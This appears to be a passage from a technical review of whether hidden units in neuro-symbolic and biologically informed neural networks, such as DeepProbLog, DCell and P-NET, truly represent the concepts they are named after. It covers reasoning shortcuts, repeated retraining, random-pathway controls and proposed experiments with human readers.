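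Checking for all such symmetries can take a long time. Deciding whether the intended meaning is the only one is coNP-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast in every case. Takemura and colleagues provide a program that uses a logic solver to check this and adds constraints until only the intended meaning remains. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible meanings in favourable cases, but in the worst case someone must label every concept whose meaning is uncertain.

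### One labelled example per concept

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested DeepProbLog, a system that passes the outputs of neural networks to a probabilistic version of Prolog. They measured how well it recognised the concepts themselves using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With one labelled example per concept, the score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-addition task that allows shortcuts, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task with pictures of simple shapes.

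Andolfi and Giunchiglia achieved this gain by combining the labels with a prototype network, which replaced the usual network. It turns each input into a vector and compares it with one reference point per concept, the average vector of that concept's labelled examples. The probability of a concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance to its reference point. With two concepts at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88.

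In a standard network, a labelled image directly corrects only the response to that image. Corrections for all other images depend only on the rules, which a shortcut also satisfies. In a prototype network, every correction also depends on how similar the image is to the labelled ones. Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate this with a picture of a dog and rules such as "a dog or cat is a mammal". The corrections for *dog*, *cat*, *duck* and *shark* are all about 1.0 in size in a standard network, but about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005 in the prototype network, so the rules can hardly push the picture towards *shark*.

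The method depends on images of the same concept forming clusters, which is more likely for digits than for street scenes. It also improved concept recognition on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images. However, in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels removed every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

### Networks compiled from recorded facts

Most of these experiments start from images, whereas the networks in the earlier sections mostly start from facts. If the data record every predicate in the bodies of the rules, the units for those predicates keep their meaning during training. For example, a network that predicts cancer from recorded smoking can have a misleading weight, but its unit for smoking can't come to represent age.

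The results also apply to templates with hidden predicates. Marconato and colleagues state their theory for rules without variables, but consider it safe to assume that shortcuts also occur with first-order rules. Exchanging *gr1* and *gr2* is a simple example of such a shortcut. Compiled networks have one advantage, because their wiring limits what a hidden unit can learn. A unit that receives input only from bob's friends can track bob's own age only to the extent that it can be inferred from their data. KBANN loses part of this protection because it adds weak links from other units.

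They also have a disadvantage, because a compiler usually lets training change the weights of the rules, whereas the car's rule is fixed. A wrong concept and a wrong rule can then compensate for each other. Marconato and colleagues call such solutions joint reasoning shortcuts and report that they can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Many remedies also work less well against them. Even when labels make the concepts accurate, training may not recover the right rules.

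The most direct remedy is to label the hidden predicate itself. In the strangers example, knowing whether one person smokes is enough to choose between the two remaining solutions, because the same function applies to everyone. Without shared weights, a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong, so in the worst case someone would have to label every combination.

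Fixing weights also preserves a hidden unit's meaning, but only if the fixed weights are on the connections into the unit. KBANN can freeze the definition of Y as "C or T", and the unit then keeps that meaning because its inputs, the DNA letters, are recorded facts. Freezing only the connections out of a unit does not fix its meaning, as the car example shows. If a frozen rule's conditions are hidden units, its meaning is uncertain whenever theirs is. The drawback of freezing is that training can't correct a wrong definition.

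A third remedy is to make the rules treat the hidden predicates differently. Without the rule that lets hydrogen belong to *gr1*, the network could no longer swap the two groups' names. For the car, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that the light can't be red and green at once. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then break a rule whenever a pedestrian appears at a green light, provided the data contain such scenes.

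In another of their examples, the training data are the digit pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum of 9 and the product of 20 right, although the paper recommends using these two labels and says they leave only the correct reading. The paper also shows that combining the sum with a label for whether the first digit is larger doesn't remove all shortcuts. Only all three labels together determine the digits in these pairs.

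Takemura and Inoue propose a remedy closer to the compilers that use matrices. They store the rules in a matrix, give each ground atom its own neural output, and report significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods. The rules themselves may explain part of the reduction. In their printed rules for the four sums, a total of 5 effectively labels the digits, because the rule requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3, while addition would also allow 3 and 2.

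Even without labels, a user can check whether a hidden unit's name is reliable by training the network several times from different random weights. If the runs predict equally well but disagree about the unit, its name is unreliable. Networks wired from biological databases have a related problem with unstable explanations. Marconato and colleagues describe a method that trains 5 to 10 networks to disagree wherever the data allow it, then reports low confidence in the affected concepts. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they may all make the same mistake, especially with KBANN, where every run starts from the same rules.

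## Experiments with biological networks and human readers

Cell biology is a demanding test of named units because the names come from large public databases and researchers act on the explanations. Thomson and Page propose compiling such databases into Neural Markov Prolog (NMP). Other researchers had already built networks whose units stand for genes, parts of the cell, or pathways (groups of reactions that together do one job). The Ideker Lab, which built an early example, calls them visible neural networks.

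These networks encode recorded relations, such as the fact that a certain gene belongs to a certain pathway. They usually contain no general rules, and different genes don't share weights. In NMP, a typical layer would be a single line:

```
pathway(P) :- gene(G), member(G,P),
    +[untethered: G,P].
```

Because G and P are untethered, every recorded membership gets its own weight, and genes added to the database later have no trained weights. The training examples are patients or cell cultures, which all go through the same network.

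### DCell and the parts of a yeast cell

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) presented DCell, which predicts how well yeast grows after some of its genes are deleted. Its wiring follows a hierarchy of cell parts and processes, called subsystems. Each subsystem has a group of units that take input only from its child subsystems and send output only to its parents. Genes are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and a single unit for growth is at the top. The team trained DCell on about 12 million measurements, most of them from yeast with two deleted genes.

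*Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a set of notes that quotes the DCell paper, gives the size of a bank as 20 to 1,075 units. Each bank has many units because a cell part can have several functions, which one number could not describe. The cell part's name therefore applies to the bank as a whole. Swapping two units in the same bank does not change any prediction, as with *gr1* and *gr2* in the toxicity template.

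Ma and colleagues ranked the subsystems by a score called relative local improvement in predictive power, which compares how well a subsystem's own units predict growth with how well its children's units do. A subsystem that only passes on its children's information gets a low score. They found that 484 subsystems, 21% of the total, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

Some of DCell's explanations agreed with independent experiments, including its explanation of why yeast lacking the genes REV7 and RAD57 grows slowly. Such examples show that DCell can explain a result correctly, but they don't establish how often it fails to.

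### How P-NET is wired

*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents P-NET, the most closely examined network of this kind. P-NET predicts from genetic data whether a prostate cancer is primary or has become metastatic and resistant to treatment. The training program builds the network from Reactome, a database of human pathways.

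Each gene unit has three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies, or is missing. Five layers of pathways follow, from narrow ones to broad biological processes. A mask, which is a matrix of zeros and ones, removes every connection that Reactome doesn't list:

y = f((M ∗ W)ᵀx + b)

Here x contains the values from the layer below, W the weights, b the biases and M the mask. The sign ∗ multiplies matching entries, and f is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A simplified example has three genes and two pathways:

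| Gene | Value | Weight to p53 regulation | Weight to hormone signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | −0.5 | −0.7 | masked |
| MDM4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | masked |
| AR | 0.6 | masked | 0.9 |

With biases of 0, the first pathway unit outputs tanh(0.35 + 0.40) = 0.64 and the second outputs tanh(0.54) = 0.49. AR can't affect the unit for p53 regulation in this layer, whatever happens in training.

The mask leaves P-NET with about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million. About 256 million of those would be in the first layer, where each of the 9,229 gene units would have 27,687 inputs and a bias.

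Elmarakeby and colleagues also attached a separate output to every hidden layer and averaged these outputs to get the final prediction. The output attached to the gene layer doesn't depend on any pathway unit, so part of each prediction bypasses the pathways that are supposed to explain it.

The data came from 1,013 tumours, of which 333 were resistant. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, higher than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. It also outperformed a dense network with the same number of weights, though the difference was statistically significant only with up to 500 training samples. On two further groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary and 80% of metastatic tumours. Patients whose primary tumours P-NET had wrongly classified as resistant were more likely to have signs of recurrence later, so some of those tumours may have been dangerous.

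### From importance scores to the laboratory

P-NET ranks its units with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for each patient with its output for a reference input and gives each unit a score for its share of the difference. If the output is 0.9 and the reference output is 0.5, for instance, the scores in each layer add up to 0.4, and some can be negative.

Elmarakeby and colleagues added up each unit's scores over all test patients and took the absolute value. The result doesn't show whether a unit pushes predictions towards primary or metastatic cancer. It can also hide units that raise the output for some patients and lower it for others. For example, a gene that adds 0.2 to the output for 50 patients and subtracts 0.2 for another 50 gets a total of 0.

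They also adjusted the scores because some genes belong to many pathways. If a unit's number of connections was more than five standard deviations above the mean, they divided its score by that number. The cut-off is sharp. If the limit were 200 connections, a unit with 200 would keep its full score, while one with 201 would keep about half a percent of it.

The highest-ranked genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, which researchers had already linked to metastatic prostate cancer. Finding them is reassuring but adds no new knowledge. The more interesting result was MDM4, whose role in treatment resistance was not well understood. MDM4 can inhibit p53, the tumour-suppressing protein that TP53 encodes.

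Several experiments supported the choice of MDM4:

- In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene constructs, prostate cancer cells that overproduced MDM4 were more resistant to the drug enzalutamide.
- Disabling MDM4 with the gene-editing method CRISPR reduced the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines by about 50 to 80% after 12 days.
- A drug that inhibits MDM4 and the related protein MDM2 had more effect on cells with normal TP53 than on cells with mutated TP53. This fits the proposed mechanism, since freeing p53 helps only if p53 works.

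These are real findings about prostate cancer, and P-NET helped researchers decide what to investigate. They are weaker evidence that the network is "fully interpretable", as the paper describes it. MDM4 is a gene unit whose three inputs are recorded facts about that gene, so its meaning was already fairly clear. The experiments did not test whether any pathway unit computes what its name suggests. A simpler analysis might also have pointed to MDM4, because extra copies of the gene were significantly more common in resistant tumours (χ² = 40.8).

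### Training P-NET fifty more times

P-NET's published ranking came from one training run with fixed random seeds. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained the network 50 times with the same data and connections but different initial weights. All the networks predicted about equally well, so there was no reason to prefer the original network's explanations.

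Many units kept similar importance scores, but a significant number did not. In two of the pathway layers, the unit that ranked first in the original network ranked second in the retrained ones, which is a fairly mild change. The scores were much less consistent for DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. The correlation between the importance scores of two retrained DTox networks ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so in the worst case, the units that one network ranked highest were those that the other ranked lowest.

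Differences like these can arise when several inputs contain the same information. If two genes are always mutated together, a network can rely on either one, and the random initial weights may determine which. Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many runs. The average is more stable, but it may not describe how any single network works. Of the 25 biology-inspired models they reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly by its developers.

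### Importance that comes from the wiring

A stable score can still be misleading. Suppose ten equally informative genes each add 0.05 to the output, and eight of them feed one pathway while two feed another. In a network that adds up its inputs, the first pathway gets an importance score of 0.40 and the second gets 0.10. The scores correctly describe how much of the signal passes through each pathway, but they differ only because the database assigns more genes to the first.

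Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this effect in P-NET with two kinds of artificial data. In the first, every gene was mutated and had extra copies in all metastatic samples, and was normal in all primary ones. Each gene alone was enough for a perfect prediction, so no gene or pathway should have scored higher than another. In the second, they kept the real genetic data but assigned the diagnoses at random, so the network could learn only chance patterns.

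| Training data | AUC on test data | Correlation of scores with those from real data |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene perfectly informative | close to 1 | 0.25 |
| Random diagnoses | close to 0.5 | 0.48 |

In both cases, some units consistently scored much higher than others across 51 training runs. The scores were also about as large with random diagnoses as with real data. A list of important pathways from P-NET can therefore look convincing even when the network has learned nothing about cancer.

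Importance was more closely related to two network-wide measures than to the number of direct connections, which was not the main cause of the bias. Reachability is the number of units from which a signal can reach a given unit, and betweenness counts the shortest paths that pass through it. P-NET's adjustment accounts for only direct connections, and the bias remained after it was applied.

To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny put the scores from real and random diagnoses on a common scale, averaged each set over all runs, and subtracted the random average from the real one. AR and MDM4, the gene tested in the laboratory experiments, kept clearly positive scores. TP53 got a negative score, although it is a known driver of prostate cancer. Biologists have studied TP53 intensively and recorded it in many pathways, partly because it is so important in cancer. Correcting for these connections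 may therefore also remove some of its real importance.

They then trained P-NET to predict metastasis separately for lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Correlations between the importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. This is plausible, but lower correlations alone can't prove it, because cancers share some causes of metastasis, and removing those from the scores would also lower the correlations.

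### Replacing real pathways with random ones

If a network's accuracy depends on its biological knowledge, false knowledge should reduce that accuracy. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 published networks. They shuffled the recorded relations but kept the number of genes in each pathway the same, so a pathway with 30 genes got 30 randomly chosen ones. They trained each version on 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

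These are some of the results. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of survival a model predicts correctly, and R² is the share of variation the model explains.

| Network | What it predicts | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
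| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| BINN | Disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| PathDNN | Response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

No network was significantly better with real pathways. Three of them, DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN, were significantly better with random ones.

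P-NET's result is given as a range because Caranzano and colleagues randomised the network in three ways. Shuffling the links between genes and pathways gave 0.896, shuffling those between pathways gave 0.887, and shuffling both gave 0.892. All three are slightly below the original 0.899, but the results varied by more than 0.02 from one split to another, so the original network may have a small real advantage that the experiment could easily have missed.

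MPVNN was tested on ten types of cancer, and its averages also hide large differences between real and random pathways on individual types. For liver cancer, real pathways gave a C-index of 0.710, compared with 0.598 for random ones, but for colorectal cancer random pathways led by 0.746 to 0.651. Random pathways did better on six types and real ones on three, with one tie. The average therefore doesn't show that the choice of connections made no difference.

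The main result is unlikely to be due to a lucky shuffle. Caranzano and colleagues repeated the test with 30 different shuffles for five networks, not including P-NET, and found nothing unusual about the first shuffle. They also removed the most informative genes step by step, in case these had hidden the benefit of the pathways, but the real and random versions remained about equally accurate.

These results are compatible with P-NET's advantage over a dense network. A network with few connections, even random ones, has fewer ways to fit chance patterns, which helps when there are far more genes than patients. KBANN's promoter experiments gave similar reason for caution decades earlier, when networks with the right connections but random initial weights did no better than standard ones. P-NET also starts from random weights, so the database determines only which connections exist.

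If the benefit comes from having few connections, the number in a biological database may not be the best. Caranzano and colleagues randomly removed between 60% and 99% of all possible connections in the same five networks. For BINN and DeepKEGG, the best of these sparsity levels performed significantly better than the database's level. Caranzano and colleagues recommend choosing the level by validation.

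### What random pathways mean for explanations

Caranzano and colleagues also compared the explanations from networks with real and random pathways. Of DeepKEGG's 100 highest-ranked features, 21 were related to tumours according to a separate database, compared with 20 when the pathways were random. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes contributed significantly to the predictions of both versions. The correlation between the rankings from real and random pathways was 0.56 for BINN and 0.40 for PASNet, which predicts cancer survival.

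Caranzano and colleagues conclude that real pathways gave no clear advantage in interpretability. This conclusion holds for finding relevant genes, which is what they measured. Genes are inputs, so their meaning doesn't depend on the wiring. The comparison doesn't cover explanations in terms of pathways, and would be hard to extend to them, because after shuffling, a unit called "cell cycle" receives a random set of genes and its name is false. They left out PathCNN for this reason, as its explanations consist of whole pathways.

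The accuracy results weaken pathway explanations more than the gene rankings do. If a network with false pathway names predicts as well as one with true names, accurate predictions can't show that the pathway units do what their names suggest. The training labels do little to make these units represent the right concepts. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that units may combine several unrelated signals, which would also make the units' names less useful.

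The real network is still more informative than the random one, because a reader knows that its "cell cycle" unit depends on genes that biologists associate with the cell cycle. If the unit is consistently important across training runs and scores higher than it does with random diagnoses, it is a reasonable candidate for laboratory work. But the database supplied the connection between these genes and the cell cycle, so the network did not discover it.

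The results also don't settle whether compiling general rules would help. Most of the 15 networks have a separate weight for each recorded relation, whereas the compilers in earlier sections share weights between groundings. PathGNN, a graph network, comes closest to those compilers. Its two versions differed by only 0.006, but its results varied by more than 0.06 between splits, so comparing the versions is a weak test.

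### Newer tests and possible remedies

Random wiring is still not a standard comparison. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), a review of the field, counts 54 papers that compared their network with an ordinary neural network, but only 22 that compared it with another biologically informed design. The review also attributes unstable explanations to redundant connections. Proposed remedies include switching off random hidden units during training and removing connections, as the network ParsVNN does. ParsVNN was more accurate than DrugCell, the Ideker Lab's version of DCell for tumours, and used up to 90% fewer genes.

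Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) report in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* that training alone can have a similar effect. This helps accuracy when a database contains errors. However, a connection in the diagram may have almost no influence in the trained network, so a reader has to check the weights before using the diagram as an explanation.

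Simulations are a better way to test explanations because researchers know which genes matter. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025) planted artificial signals in data and checked whether P-NET could find them. P-NET had difficulty when there were few samples, the signal was weak, or the relevant changes were rare. It missed very rare changes even when their effect was strong, as did random forests, a standard method based on decision trees.

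P-NET needed more samples to detect signals that depend on a combination of genes, and it tended to miss them when simpler signals dominated. This is a serious limitation, because detecting combinations is a major reason to use a deep network. For example, many cancers develop only after both copies of a protective gene fail, and the two failures may appear in different kinds of data.

*Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) gives a more favourable result for plants. It used simulated data on shoot branching, with known pathways, and training sets of 500 to 20,000 plant lines. When there were fewer lines than inputs, the network wired from pathways consistently beat both ridge regression, a linear method, and a fully connected network. With more data, the fully connected network performed as well. The wiring therefore helps when data are scarce,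 but the benefit could come from having the correct connections or just from having few of them. A comparison with a randomly wired network that has equally few connections could separate these effects.

### What a test with readers would need

None of these P-NET studies measured what people can do with its explanations. Elmarakeby and colleagues checked the explanations against published research and cell experiments, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained the network repeatedly, and Caranzano and colleagues used gene databases. A biologist could still misunderstand an explanation that passed all these tests, or find a false one convincing because the names in it are familiar.

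Muggleton and co-authors (2018) studied whether people could apply logic programs that a machine had learned, and how naming invented predicates affected them. Ai and co-authors (2021) studied when learned programs, given as explanations, harm people's performance. These experiments concern written rules, so the same approach could test whether readers can use the rules that MofN extracts, or an invented predicate like *new1*. But someone could apply every rule correctly and still mispredict a compiled network's output, because the rules leave out the network's weights.

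For that reason, a test of a compiled network should ask readers about the network itself. They could see the wiring, the weights and one patient's data, then predict how the output would change if one gene were normal. Running the network would show whether they were right. A second group could get the same network with its pathway names replaced by numbers, which would show whether the names help.

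A third group could get a randomly wired network that predicts equally well but keeps the original pathway names. If these readers were as confident in their explanations as readers given the real network, the names would be making the explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate.
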